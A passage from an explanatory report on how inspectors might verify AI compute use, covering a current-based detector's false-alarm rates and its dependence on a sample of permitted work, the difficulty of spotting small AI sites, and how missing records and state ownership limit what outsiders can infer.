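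This is strong evidence that electrical current can reveal the type of work, but the method needs more development before it can be used at a whole site. If 10,000 chips each had a detector with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms. The rate is also unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. The detector also depends on a good sample of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the detector signaled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A corrupted sample can also make it miss training without any warning.

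The sensor has to be close to the chip, so the method would help inspectors whom the owner had already let in. A utility's meter at the substation would be a poor substitute at a site like Rockdale, because it would also measure the power used by the bitcoin machines.

### Small sites, closed records and state owners

Below about 10 megawatts, where Clymer's image classifier failed, other traces also become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a one-megawatt AI site may need only the sort of chillers used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The large number of ordinary buildings also makes false matches much more common. If one building in 100,000 held such a site, a building with a set of traces 1,000 times as likely at those sites as elsewhere would still have only about a 1 percent chance of holding one. An idle mill is more likely to hold one than a random building, so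 a list of old sites would help, but an outsider would probably still need a tip from someone who had been inside.

A missing document means little in places that publish few records. If Pennsylvania's files contain no generator permit for a site, that is fair evidence that the owner has not yet asked to install many. In a country that publishes no such files, an outsider would find nothing whether the site had 200 generators or none, so finding nothing should not change the estimate. Operators may also try to conceal traces, so a lack of them does not prove that a site is unused.

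State-owned companies leave fewer commercial traces for ordinary reasons. A state company that builds a data center on its own smelter's land may need no deed, bank loan or outside tenant, and it may have no shareholders to inform. Chinese approvals and tenders show that state projects can still leave detailed records, but governments can choose what to publish.

This secrecy should not count as evidence of AI. Scher and Thiergart note that some government data centers run classified networks and that their owners may refuse inspections for that reason, whether or not the buildings contain AI chips.
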